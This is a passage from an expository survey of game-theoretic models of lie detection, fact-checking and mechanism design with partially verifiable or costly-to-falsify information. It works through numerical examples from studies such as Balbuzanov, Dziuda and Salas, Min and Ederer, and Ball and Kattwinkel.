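The receiver punishes liars without having committed to do so. When everyone is honest, flags never appear, so Bayes' rule does not restrict the receiver's beliefs after seeing one. It may conclude that the liar is of type 0 or of type 1, which makes the corresponding extreme action its best response. Balbuzanov's example is a lawyer deciding how much to rely on a witness who thinks her memory is better than it is. The lawyer leaves her out of the case if he catches her pretending to know a great deal, and relies heavily on her testimony if he catches her pretending to know little. She wants neither outcome. The construction would fail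 if the sender's bias were large enough that she would not mind too high an action.

The model allows the belief that a sender who falsely claims 0.3 is of type 1, but gives no reason for it. In support of the honest equilibrium, Balbuzanov shows that no group of types could upset it with a new announcement that only they would want to make. On average, the sender also does at least as well under full honesty as in equilibria where neighbouring types pool. But the equilibria of cheap talk also survive as long as some lies escape detection, so a weak detector makes full honesty possible but does not guarantee it.

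### Detectors that are too good

With precise claims, a detector that catches 99 per cent of lies can be worse for the receiver than one that catches half. Let b = 0.1 and q = 0.99, and consider a false claim of 0.1. If the receiver answers a flag on this claim with an action of 0.2 or less, type 0 will make the claim, because being caught leaves it no worse off than honesty and escaping gives it its ideal action. If the answer is above 0.2, some other type wants exactly that action and can get it 99 times in 100 by telling a lie it expects the detector to catch. For example, if the answer is 1, type 0.9 would claim 0.1 to get it. Full honesty returns only at q = 1, because the receiver can then answer every flag with 0 and no liar escapes.

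Vague claims solve this problem. Each type t says roughly "my type is at least t", and the receiver takes an unflagged claim at its lowest value. A sender of type 0.9 that says "at least 0.1" is now telling the truth, so it cannot trigger the flag, and the receiver chooses 0.1. Balbuzanov proves that full honesty is then possible at every q above the lower limit in the table. He also suggests that a receiver may recognise a lie designed to be caught, for instance because it contradicts well-known facts. The receiver could deter such lies by answering them with 0.

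A fine makes the receiver's beliefs more plausible. If a caught liar also pays F, the receiver can answer every flag with 0, as if only the lowest type would lie. The best a liar can do is to get its ideal action when it escapes. When caught, it loses at least b² + F, so full honesty is an equilibrium if

q(b² + F) ≥ b².

With b = 0.1 and F = 0.02, this requires q to be at least 1/3. If the receiver learned of the lie only after acting, the fine alone would have to deter lying, and q would have to be at least 1/2.

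### Senders who always want to seem better

Full honesty cannot be achieved if the sender wants the highest possible action whatever its type, because an honest sender of type 0 already gets the worst response and has nothing to lose by lying. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied this case in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018). Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe Dziuda and Salas's equilibrium using two cut-offs, t and a higher one, l. Types above t tell the truth, while types below t lie by claiming to be a random type above l. The receiver believes a claim between t and l if it is not flagged as a lie. It answers any unflagged claim above l with the action l, because the sender may be lying. If a claim is flagged, the receiver learns that the type is below t.

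The cut-offs are easy to calculate if types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the sender's payoff is the action itself. A caught liar gets t/2, the average type among liars, while one who escapes gets l. Type t must be indifferent between lying and honesty, so

t = q(t/2) + (1 − q)l.

Liars must also choose each claim above l just often enough to bring the receiver's response down to l, so they make the highest claims most often. Together, the two conditions give t = 2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q) and l = 1 − t.

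| Detection probability q | Types that lie | They claim to be above | Types revealed exactly | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | lowest 46% | 0.54 | 8% | 0.074 |
| 1/2 | lowest 40% | 0.60 | 20% | 0.059 |
| 3/4 | lowest 29% | 0.71 | 43% | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | lowest 15% | 0.85 | 69% | 0.011 |

When detection improves, fewer senders lie, but those who still do tell bigger lies and gain more when they are not caught. A sender that can commit to a reporting policy instead lies more often as detection improves. Detecting half of all lies removes less than a third of the receiver's error, which is 0.083 with no information. With partly shared interests and b = 0.1, detecting one lie in twenty could remove all of the error.

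Unlike in Kartik's model, where almost everyone exaggerates and the receiver can subtract the exaggeration, the worst types here claim to be the best, and the receiver cannot tell an undetected liar from an honest sender. At q = 1/2, an honest sender of type 0.95 therefore gets an action of only 0.6. Middling types are honest because being caught would lower the action they get. If a sender of type 0.5 were caught lying, the receiver would take it for an average liar and choose 0.2.

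Other equilibria are possible. For example, all types could claim to be 1, and the receiver could choose 1/2 whether or not the claim is flagged. If the receiver assumes that any sender who claims something else is type 0, no sender gains by deviating. But the receiver must then treat an unflagged claim of 0.9 as proof of the worst type, even though nothing suggests that the claim is false. Getting a single informative equilibrium requires restricting what the receiver may believe after unexpected messages. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas make two assumptions about such beliefs and also consider only a special environment.

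### Paying to check

Using a detector usually takes money or effort, so Sadakane and Tam let the receiver decide after each claim whether to inspect it. The sender again always wants a higher action. If nobody lied, the receiver would have no reason to inspect, but without inspections every sender would lie. Detection can therefore help the receiver only if some lying occurs.

When types are uniformly distributed, the best equilibrium for the receiver divides them into three groups. High types make precise, true claims, low types imitate them, and the receiver inspects these claims at random. Types in the middle make a vague but true claim that the receiver never inspects. The value of the information from inspections exactly equals their cost, so the receiver gains only by deterring the middle types from lying.

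Sadakane and Tam find that an inspection that shows only whether the sender's claim was false is more useful than one that reveals the sender's true type, when both cost the same. If the receiver learned the exact type of every sender it inspected, it would treat a liar no worse than an honest sender of the same type, so everyone would exaggerate and hope to avoid inspection. A receiver that learns only that the claim was false suspects the worst, and this suspicion penalizes the liar. They take this as an argument for fact-checkers to concentrate on judging whether politicians' statements are true rather than on educating the public about the underlying issues.

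### Detectors that also flag the truth

Sadakane and Tam cite psychological studies in which lie detection was nearly 70 per cent accurate, or 85 per cent with trained interviewers. Such detectors will usually flag some true statements too. Suppose the detector in the product example flags a true claim with probability α. If all senders say "it works", an unflagged claim is true with probability (1 − α)/((1 − α) + 2(1 − q)), and the receiver approves it only if q is at least (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.3, the detector has to catch at least 65 per cent of lies, compared with 50 per cent when it never flags true claims, and the receiver still rejects 30 per cent of good products.

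Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study such detectors when the sender and receiver are in direct conflict. The sender has one of two types and sends one of two messages. The receiver tries to guess the type, and the sender wants the guess to be wrong. If one type is much more common than the other, the receiver ignores both the message and the detector's flag and guesses the common type. If the types are more evenly mixed, both sides randomise.

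In that case, the detector's settings strongly affect how often senders tell the truth. Suppose the types are equally likely and the two kinds of wrong guess are equally bad. With a detector that flags 90 per cent of lies and 30 per cent of true messages, 75 per cent of messages are true. With one that flags 70 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of true messages, 25 per cent are true. (These figures follow the paper's proofs, which do not match the sender strategies printed in its theorems.) This sender wants its true messages to be discredited, so frequent false alarms encourage honesty.

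The receiver gains nothing from the extra honesty, because it guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time with either detector. A detector that flags 80 per cent of lies and 20 per cent of true messages would raise that to 80 per cent. In numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues find that, for a given gap between these two flagging rates, the receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags true messages, but they do not prove it.

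A more accurate detector can also help the deceiver. In their application, the sender defends a computer network of real systems and honeypots, which are decoys that record an attacker's actions. The defender can make a honeypot look busy or a real system look idle, and the attacker may notice the pretence. The attacker wants to attack real systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the attacker to do the reverse. In their example, the attacker gains 15 by attacking a real system instead of withdrawing, and 22 by withdrawing from a honeypot instead of attacking it.

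Suppose 10 systems in 100 are honeypots. If the attacker's detector flags 60 per cent of pretences and 40 per cent of honest appearances, a system is probably real whether or not it is flagged, so the attacker attacks all 100. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, the attacker follows the evidence, classifies 90 of the 100 systems correctly, and attacks 81 real systems and one honeypot. The defender suffers nine fewer attacks on real systems but also traps nine fewer attackers, so it benefits if an attack on a real system harms it more than an attack on a honeypot helps it. The attacker also benefits, because it avoids nine honeypots and misses only nine real systems.

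The seller in the product example benefited from detection for the same reason. Without useful evidence, the receiver always took the action the sender disliked, but with a good enough detector, the receiver sometimes chose otherwise. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders who use decoys should not always try to remove every clue that gives the decoys away.

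## Lie detection against a sender who commits to a reporting policy

In the lie-detection models discussed so far, the sender cannot commit to a reporting policy. Min and Ederer add a lie detector to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which the sender can commit. They find that the sender lies more when detection improves, and that a weak detector does not make the receiver better off.

Their model has two states. In the product example, the product is either good (it works) or bad (it doesn't). The sender fixes in advance how often it will lie in each state, and the detector again flags only false messages, each with probability q. The sender cares only about approval and pays no fine for a detected lie.

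### How extra lies cancel better detection

As before, one product in three works, and the receiver approves if it believes with probability at least 1/2 that the product does. Suppose the sender always tells the truth about good products and lies about bad ones with probability x. An unflagged "it works" is then true with probability

1 / (1 + 2x(1 − q)).

Without a detector, the sender chooses x = 1/2, which brings this probability down to 1/2. If a detector caught a quarter of all lies and the sender kept x at 1/2, an unflagged claim would be true with probability 4/7, and the receiver would decide correctly 75 per cent of the time instead of 67. But a belief of 1/2 is enough for approval, so the sender raises x to 2/3, which brings the belief back down to 1/2.

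The sender's real limit is the number of lies that escape detection. Since a third of all products work, the receiver will approve unflagged claims as long as no more than another third of all products are bad ones with an undetected lie. The sender therefore keeps x(1 − q) at 1/2, which gives

x = 1 / (2(1 − q)).

As q rises from 0 to 1/2, the sender goes from lying about half of its bad products to lying about all of them. It wins approval two thirds of the time throughout, and the receiver does no better than if it rejected everything. Above q = 1/2, the sender cannot lie any more often, so better detection lowers its approval rate.

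The detector helps the receiver only when q exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the prior odds to the odds at which the receiver approves. For the prosecutor whose defendants are guilty with probability 0.3, the threshold is 1 − (0.3/0.7)/1, or 57 per cent. If only one defendant in ten were guilty, it would be 89 per cent. A sceptical receiver therefore needs a better detector, because a sender facing such a receiver starts out lying less and has more room to lie more. Min and Ederer note that a receiver would pay for detection only if it raised q above this threshold.

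### Lying about a good product

When q is above 1/2, the sender also lies about some of its good products. There are only two states, so catching such a lie proves that the product works.

If q is 3/4, a sender that lies about every bad product and tells the truth about every good one wins approval with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2. Suppose the sender instead says "it doesn't work" about some good products. If the detector flags the message, the receiver approves. Without a flag, the receiver may still approve if enough of the products described this way are good. The sender can then admit that some bad products don't work and still win approval for them, because the detector never flags true statements.

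When the detector catches three quarters of lies (q = 3/4), the sender's best policy is to say "it doesn't work" about 8/15 of good products and 1/15 of bad ones. The receiver then sees an unflagged "it doesn't work" for 2/15 of good products and 1/15 of bad ones. Bad products are twice as common, so this message is equally likely to come from a good or a bad product, and the receiver is just willing to approve. The same holds for an unflagged "it works". The receiver rejects only when the detector flags "it works" as a lie.

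| Detection probability q | Bad products called good | Good products called bad | All messages that are false | Probability of approval | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1/4 | 67% | 0% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 93% | 53% | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 81% | 91% | 42% | 91% |
| 1 | any | any | any | 33% | 100% |

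Lying about good products gives the sender a modest gain. At q = 3/4, it raises approval from 50 to 53 per cent and lowers the share of correct decisions from 83 to 80 per cent. The share of false messages is a poor measure of how well informed the receiver is. When q is close to 1, nearly every message is false, yet the receiver learns nearly everything because it can reverse what the sender says.

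### False alarms and independent inspection

A detector that sometimes flags true messages hurts the sender without helping the receiver, as long as both detection and false alarms are rare enough. If it catches a quarter of all lies and flags 5 per cent of true messages, approval falls from 67 to 63 per cent. False alarms lead the receiver to reject some good products, and the sender has to lie a little less to keep unflagged claims credible. The receiver is still right 67 per cent of the time.

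An inspector who examines the product itself is much more useful than a lie detector. Suppose the inspector finds out with probability q whether the product works. The sender cannot make up for this by changing its messages, because they don't affect what the receiver learns from the inspection. When the inspector finds nothing, the receiver is right two thirds of the time, as before. Overall, the receiver is therefore right 75 per cent of the time at q = 1/4 and 83 per cent at q = 1/2, compared with 67 per cent for a lie detector with the same q. Sadakane and Tam ranked the two the other way round when the sender could not commit, because suspicion of caught liars then deters some lies, whereas a committed sender has already allowed for that suspicion in its policy.

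### More than two states

With three or more states, a flag no longer reveals the truth, and Min and Ederer prove that the sender can then make the detector useless. Both sides' payoffs are the same as without detection, even if the detector catches every lie. (If the sender has several equally good policies, the proof assumes that it picks the one the receiver likes best.)

For example, let a product's quality be 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and let the receiver approve if it expects a quality of at least 3/4. Without a detector, the sender uses one message for qualities 1/2 and 1, which average exactly 3/4, and another for quality 0. The sender wins approval two thirds of the time. With a detector, the sender can convey the same information by saying "the quality is 0" when it is 1/2 or 1, and "the quality is 1" when it is 0. Every message is false, so the detector flags them all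 at the same rate and the receiver learns nothing from a flag.

This policy requires a receiver who knows the code and ignores the literal meaning of the words. Few sellers would describe their best products as worthless, and even a small fine for each caught lie would make the policy expensive. A sender can get the same result more naturally with vague statements, which also work when there are only two states. The sender says "the product may or may not work" about every good product and half of the bad ones, and admits that the rest don't work. All of these statements are true, so even a perfectly accurate detector of literal lies has nothing to flag, and the receiver still approves two thirds of the time.

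If the receiver can choose among several levels of approval instead of two, even a weak detector hurts the sender, unless the receiver's prior belief is low enough or high enough. In the product example, the prior is low.

### How much commitment the sender needs

A sender that commits to lying about two thirds of its bad products must resist lying about the rest. No single message shows whether it has kept to the policy, because the policy permits a lie in most bad cases. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, in persuasion without a detector, a sender gains from commitment if and only if its best policy involves randomising.

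Min and Ederer therefore let the policy bind only with some probability. When it does not bind, the sender says whatever suits it once it knows the state, and the receiver cannot tell whether the policy was binding. In the product example, the sender can fully offset a detector with q = 1/4 if its policy binds at least a third of the time. If it binds exactly a third of the time, the sender is honest in those cases and always says "it works" in the rest, so it lies about two thirds of its bad products, as it would with full commitment.

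Lying about both good and bad products when q is above 1/2 takes far more commitment. The receiver must approve after either message if it sees no flag, and the detector never flags the truth, so a sender free to choose would always tell the truth about a bad product. The sender therefore lies about bad products only when the policy binds. Under the best policy, the sender lies about at least 93 per cent of bad products, so the policy must bind at least 93 per cent of the time. The extra lying at low q is therefore the more robust prediction.

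With partial commitment, better detection can also harm the receiver. Suppose the policy binds one time in three. When q is below 1/4, the sender cannot make an unflagged "it works" convincing, even if it is honest whenever the policy binds. Its best strategy is to say "it doesn't work" about good products and hope to be caught. The receiver approves only when that lie is flagged, so it never approves a bad product. As q approaches 1/4, the receiver decides correctly almost 75 per cent of the time, while the sender gets approval only 8 per cent of the time.

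At q = 1/4, an unflagged "it works" becomes just convincing enough for the receiver to approve the product. The sender switches to praising its products, its approval rate jumps to 67 per cent, and the receiver's accuracy drops to 67 per cent. Accuracy stays there until q reaches 1/2 and then rises again. With a detector that catches 60 per cent of lies, the receiver's accuracy is 73 per cent, slightly lower than with one that catches 24 per cent.

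A sender without commitment causes a similar drop at q = 1/2, where accuracy falls from almost 83 per cent to 67 if the two sides play the sender's best equilibrium. The receiver is harmed when the sender's claims become persuasive, and commitment only lowers the q at which this happens.

A lower verification cost can similarly hurt receivers who choose whether to verify. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) studies a committed sender who first provides public information to receivers with different standards for acceptance. For some ranges of verification cost, a reduction leads the sender to provide no public information, and the receivers' own checks do not make up for the loss.

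### Punishment and the evidence on lying

In Dziuda and Salas's model, where the sender cannot commit, better detection reduces lying. Commitment explains only part of the contrast with the case where the sender commits, because middling types in their model have something to lose if caught, unlike a sender with a bad product when there are two states and no fine.

A large enough fine changes the result. Suppose a caught liar pays 2, twice what an approval is worth. A lie about a bad product then gains 1 with probability 1 − q and loses 2 with probability q, so it is profitable only when q is below 1/3. As detection improves, a committed sender first lies about more of its bad products, from half at q = 0 to almost three quarters just below q = 1/3, and then stops lying altogether. Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022), a blog post on the model, points out that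 the model's receivers cannot punish lies, and that if they could, even detection after the decision could help.

Min and Ederer cite Donald Trump as a motivating example. He made more than 20,000 false or misleading claims as president, and the rate rose while journalists checked him more closely. The timing fits their model but is weak evidence for it, since journalists may have checked him more closely because he was making more false claims.

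More direct tests suggest the opposite. Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a device flagged false messages with some probability. Senders did not lie more often with the device than without it, a result one would expect if they disliked lying. If the sender in the product example behaved like this at q = 1/4, the receiver would get the full improvement from 67 to 75 per cent.

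Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with a fact-checking company to check the public statements of randomly chosen national politicians. After negative fact-checks, politicians made fewer incorrect statements, a reduction of about a quarter of a standard deviation that lasted at least two months. Politicians can lose votes or reputation when someone exposes a lie, so this setting is closer to the case with a fine. The politicians also became less likely to make verifiable statements, which resembles the retreat into vague but true messages. The fall in incorrect statements therefore overstates how much better informed voters became.

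### Fact-checkers with aims of their own

So far q has been a fixed property of the detector, but fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Levkun (2022), in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, gives this choice to a fact-checker with its own interests. The fact-checker commits to a checking policy, while the sender cannot commit and may stay silent. Each check has a cost c and sometimes fails. A successful check confirms a true claim or exposes a false one.

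Suppose one check in five fails. Without checks, the receiver in the product example rejects everything. If the fact-checker checks every claim, the receiver approves four fifths of the good products and none of the bad ones, and decides correctly 93 per cent of the time. Checking therefore helps a sender without commitment, whereas a better detector never helps a fully committed one. Without commitment, the sender has no approvals to lose and needs the fact-checker to confirm its true claims.

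Levkun shows that the fact-checker's best policy is to check fully if the cost c is below a threshold and never check if it is above. In his model, the sender gains 1 from any approval. In the product example, the receiver gains 1/2 from approving a good product and loses 1/2 from approving a bad one. A fact-checker who shares the receiver's interests then checks up to a cost of 0.2, and one who wants the sender to win checks up to 0.4. One who wants the sender to lose never checks, because the receiver rejects every product when nothing is checked. At a cost of 0.3, the receiver is therefore better off with a fact-checker who favours the sender than with one who shares the receiver's interests.

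This comparison depends on the size of each side's gains relative to the cost of checking. If the receiver also gained 1 from approving a good product, the two thresholds would be equal. The figures also assume the equilibrium that is best for the fact-checker, in which half of the senders with bad products stay silent and need no checking. If all of them lied, both thresholds would fall by a third. The roles reverse when the receiver would approve by default, so that a fact-checker hostile to the sender has a strong reason to check and a friendly one has none.

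Voters may find it hard to tell how a fact-checker is biased. According to Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, a strong bias towards Democrats and a weak bias towards Republicans could produce the same patterns in fact-checking.

A second fact-checker does not necessarily help, because each would rather the other did the checking. Suppose two fact-checkers share the receiver's interests and each check has a cost of 0.15. Either would check every claim if it were alone, and would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Together, they can end up in an equilibrium where each successfully checks only 25 per cent of claims. At least one succeeds for 44 per cent of claims, so the receiver approves only slightly more than half as many good products as it would with a single fact-checker. In the other equilibria at this cost, one checks every claim and the other checks none. Both check every claim only when the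 cost is below 0.04, and the success rate then rises to 96 per cent.

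## Claims that only some senders can make, and rules that tolerate lies

A lie detector with a fixed detection probability is equally likely to catch any lie. In other settings, the lies a sender can tell without being caught depend on its type. For example, a few weeks of coaching may let an average student pass for a good one, but not for a brilliant one. A college that knows this may do best with a rule under which some students misrepresent themselves.

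In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) gave each type of sender its own set of possible claims, which always includes the truth. The sender can make only the claims in its set, and none carries a direct penalty. The receiver commits to a rule that assigns an outcome to every claim, and the sender then makes the available claim whose outcome it likes best.

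### The revelation principle and how it fails

If every sender can make every claim, the receiver never needs a rule that makes anyone lie. For any rule, there is an honest rule (one under which telling the truth is every type's best choice) that gives each type the same outcome, a result known as the revelation principle. Suppose that type 2 claims to be type 3 under the old rule. The new rule attaches to claim 2 the outcome that claim 3 used to bring, so type 2 gets the same outcome by telling the truth. The new rule does the same for every other type. Nobody gains by lying under it, because every outcome it offers was already available to every type under the old rule.

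Green and Laffont showed that the revelation principle can fail when some lies are impossible. Suppose coaching can raise a student's test result by one level, up to a maximum of 3. Type 1 can then claim 1 or 2, type 2 can claim 2 or 3, and type 3 can claim only 3. All three types want a scholarship, but the college wants to give one only to types 2 and 3.

The college can do this by rewarding claim 3 alone. Type 3 makes that claim honestly, type 2 makes it with the help of coaching, and type 1 cannot make it. The college knows that a student who claims 3 may be of type 2, so the lie does not mislead it about anything that matters. No rule under which students tell the truth achieves the same result. For type 2 to tell the truth and still get the scholarship, the college must reward claim 2, which type 1 can also make. The proof of the revelation principle fails here because it moves type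 2's reward from claim 3 to claim 2, where type 1 can get it too.

The college depends on type 2's ability to lie. If type 2 could claim only 2, type 1 could say everything that type 2 could, and no rule would separate them.

Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules out such cases. It requires that if one type can claim to be a second, and the second can claim to be a third, then the first can also claim to be the third. The example violates this condition because type 1 can claim to be type 2 and type 2 can claim to be type 3, but type 1 cannot claim to be type 3. When the condition holds, moving a reward from a lie to the truth never makes it available to a new type, so the proof works. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for the principle.

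Hard evidence usually satisfies the condition. If one applicant can pass for a second by hiding a certificate, and the second can pass for a third by hiding one more, the first can pass for the third by hiding both. A limit on the size of a lie violates the condition, since two exaggerations within the limit may add up to one that exceeds it.

Restoring the condition does not necessarily help the receiver. If coaching could also raise type 1 to level 3, the principle would hold again, but the college could no longer keep type 1 from getting the scholarship.

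*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with two outcomes and senders who all have the same preferences. No known method always finds the best rule quickly when there are many types.

### Separating what senders say from what they can show

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, argues that the revelation principle fails only because a claim in Green and Laffont's model is both a statement and a piece of evidence. For example, a man with only $10 can say that he has $20, but he cannot produce $20 as evidence.

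Strausz therefore first lets the sender freely claim to be any type. The rule then specifies the evidence that the sender must present and the outcome. In the example, a student who says "I am type 2" must produce a level 3 result to get the scholarship. Type 1 cannot produce that result, so it gains nothing by claiming to be type 2. Type 2 now tells the truth and gets coached because the rule requires it. With rules of this kind, the revelation principle always holds.

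The college did not need such a rule, because refusing the scholarship was enough to discourage students from submitting a level 2 result. Strausz shows that this works generally if some outcome is bad for every type and the receiver can accept free messages alongside the evidence. Without such an outcome, the receiver may need the power to demand specific evidence.

Asking for more than one claim can help even more. Suppose the college wants to give the scholarship only to type 2, perhaps because type 3 students already have other funding. One claim is not enough, since type 1 can also claim 2 and type 3 can also claim 3. The college can instead demand both claims, which only type 2 can make. Deneckere and Severinov (2001), in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs*, prove that, when each claim is either free or impossible, a receiver can achieve the most by asking senders for every claim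 they can make. They point out that people already report their income separately on tax forms, mortgage applications and college financial aid forms.

Senders can still withhold claims. Type 2 can pass for type 3 by submitting only a level 3 result, so the college cannot reward type 3 and exclude type 2. The theoretical result also requires that senders can combine their claims freely. *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) shows that when they cannot, a single round of messages may not be enough.

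### Tolerating costly falsification

Most lies are possible at some cost. A sharecropper can understate her harvest by hiding part of it, but hiding and storing grain takes effort. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied contracts in which one party dislikes risk and has an uncertain income that it can falsify, while the other party does not mind risk. The landlord could insure the sharecropper fully by taking each extra bag she harvests, so that she always keeps the same amount. But she would then hide grain whenever hiding a bag costs her less than the bag is worth.

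For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents all falsification keeps the payment constant when the harvest is small. Above some level, the payment rises by less than one bag for each extra bag harvested, so the sharecropper still bears some of the risk. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes. They also give conditions under which preventing all falsification is best.

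The scholarship example shows how tolerating falsification can be better than preventing it. Suppose the scholarship is worth 1 to every student, and coaching costs 0.4 for one level of exaggeration and 1.6 for two, so the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, as in Kartik's model. The three types are equally common. The college gains 1 for each scholarship that goes to type 2 or 3 and loses 1 for each that goes to type 1. It cannot charge students.

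If the college rewards only claim 3, type 2 students pay 0.4 for coaching, while type 1 students don't get coached because it would cost them 1.6. The college gains 0.67 per student on average, or 0.53 if it counts the coaching cost as its own loss. Under an honest rule, a student's chance of a scholarship can be at most 0.4 higher than that of the student one level below, because otherwise the lower student would get coached. The best honest rule gives types 1, 2 and 3 a scholarship with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the college gains only 0.47. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise notes that the best rule may ask people to submit falsified scores.

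### When honest rules lose nothing

The college gains from tolerating a lie because type 2's small lie would be a large, costly one for type 1. If every lie costs the same, this advantage disappears. In *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation* (Severinov and Tam, 2019), a buyer who misreports how much she values a good bears a fixed cost C, whatever the size of the lie. Suppose a seller's rule leads some buyers to lie. The seller can ask them to tell the truth instead and raise their price by C. These buyers are as well off as before, and the seller earns C more from each. Nobody else wants to imitate them, because that would now mean paying the higher price and bearing the cost of a lie.

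The possibility of lying still affects the prices the seller can charge. In Severinov and Tam's example, a buyer of type t values a quantity q at tq − q²/2, types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and production is free. The efficient quantity for each buyer is q = t. If lying is free, the seller sells nothing to the lower half of buyers, because offering them a good deal would tempt higher types to take it. With any positive C, the seller sells something to every buyer whose type is above 0, because it can offer a low type a quantity so small that no higher type would gain as much as C by pretending to be that type.

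At C = 0.1, the seller sells the efficient quantity to all types below 0.16 and above 0.77, and less to those in between. At C = 0.25, everyone gets the efficient quantity and pays what it is worth to them. This is possible because if type 1 pretends to be type t, it gets t units at a price that leaves type t with no gain, and so gains t(1 − t), which is at most 0.25. The seller's average profit is then 1/6, twice what it earns when lying is free, while the buyers' average gain falls from 1/24 to zero, even though nobody lies in either case.

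Honest rules can also be enough when bigger lies cost more. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, study when the revelation principle holds despite costly misreporting. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, cite an earlier version for the result that the principle holds if lying costs satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, type 1's cost of claiming to be type 3 must be no more than type 1's cost of claiming to be type 2 plus type 2's cost of claiming to be type 3. A fixed cost per lie satisfies this, and so does a cost proportional to the size of the lie. If each lie is either free or infinitely costly, the inequality reduces to the nested range condition.

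The argument again requires a receiver that can charge a sender what the lie would have cost it. In the scholarship example, where the triangle inequality fails (1.6 is more than 0.4 + 0.4), a charge of 0.4 for claim 2 would not be enough, because type 1 would pay only 0.8 in total for a scholarship worth 1. The college would have to charge 0.6 for claim 2, and then 0.2 for claim 3 so that type 2 does not switch to it. Types 2 and 3 would both be worse off than under the rule that lets type 2 lie, although the college would receive the money.

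Asking the same question repeatedly can also restore honesty. If the college asks for the student's level on three separate forms, and each false answer costs 0.4, claiming 2 on all of them costs type 1 a total of 1.2. The college can then reward honest claims of 2 and 3 without any student incurring a lying cost. Deneckere and Severinov prove that, with finitely many types and no free lies, a receiver can reach any outcome this way at no cost to the sender.

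If types vary continuously, tiny lies may cost almost nothing, and some exaggeration remains. Asking n times then has the same effect as multiplying Kartik's k by n, and in his model both the exaggeration and its total cost shrink to zero as k grows. Deneckere and Severinov similarly find that, under mild conditions, enough reports let the receiver get arbitrarily close to any smooth rule with arbitrarily small communication costs. These results assume that each repetition of a lie costs as much as the first, which isn't true of a sharecropper who has already hidden her grain and can write the same false figure on any number of forms.

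### Tests that impostors sometimes pass

Verification can also be uncertain. Sellers who offer student discounts often use online services that ask for a document or question the buyer, and some false claims get through. To model such a system, Ball and Kattwinkel start with the tests rather than with the probability that each type passes for each other type, because that probability depends on which test the receiver chooses.

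In this model, a test is defined by the probability that each type passes it if it tries. The sender first states its type at no cost, the receiver then picks a test, and the outcome depends on the statement and the result. Anyone can fail on purpose, for instance by leaving a question blank, and the receiver cannot tell whether a failure was deliberate. The receiver can therefore reserve a prize for good pianists but not for bad ones, because a good pianist can play badly. The receiver loses nothing by using only rules under which senders state their types honestly, as in Strausz's model, and also try to pass the test.

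Suppose that 90 per cent of real students and 30 per cent of other buyers can pass test A, while 60 per cent of students and 30 per cent of others can pass test B. A seller that uses B can replace it with A. If it accepts two thirds of those who pass A and nobody who fails, it accepts 60 per cent of students, as before, but only 20 per cent of others. In general, A is better than B for checking a claim if the receiver can convert results on A so that the true type succeeds as often as on B and no other type succeeds more often. The conversion must not favour those who fail A, because senders would then fail on purpose.

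If one test is better in this sense than every other test, the receiver needs only that test for the claim, whatever outcomes it wants to reach. Such a test may not exist. In the scholarship example, type 2 can pass a test for level 2 or one for level 3. Neither test is better, because the level 3 test keeps out type 1 and the level 2 test keeps out type 3, so the college has to choose based on which type it wants to exclude.

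Let α(j|i) be the probability that type i passes the test for claim j, and suppose that honest senders always pass. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the test for each claim is the best one available exactly when

α(3|2) × α(2|1) ≤ α(3|1)

holds for every choice of three types in the roles of 1, 2 and 3. If each probability is either 0 or 1, this is the nested range condition. It also holds if every lie escapes detection with the same probability, as in the models of Balbuzanov and of Dziuda and Salas, because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself. It fails if type 1 passes for type 2 and type 2 for type 3 with probability 0.8 each, but type 1 passes for type 3 with probability only 0.5.

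When the condition holds, the receiver's problem is much simpler, and Ball and Kattwinkel use it to work out what a seller should charge. Suppose a seller has one item that costs it nothing, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer who misstates her valuation by d passes the test with probability exp(−λd), where λ measures the test's precision. If she fails, she gets nothing and pays nothing. Ball and Kattwinkel's formulas give the following results.

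| Precision λ | Chance that a claim 0.1 too low passes | Lowest price | Highest price | Seller's average profit | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.121 |
| no limit | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without verification, the seller charges everyone 0.5. With it, buyers who value the item more pay more, and they don't claim a lower valuation because they might lose the item. The seller gains each time the test becomes more precise. Buyers as a group gain slightly from a weak test, because the seller starts to serve people who would not buy at the single price. They lose once the test is precise enough for the seller to charge them most of what the item is worth to them.

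These figures depend on the buyer's right to walk away after failing the test. If the seller could fine her heavily for failing, even a weak test would work almost as well as a perfect one. Ball and Kattwinkel cite Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, for this point. A heavy fine would be risky if honest buyers sometimes failed the test.

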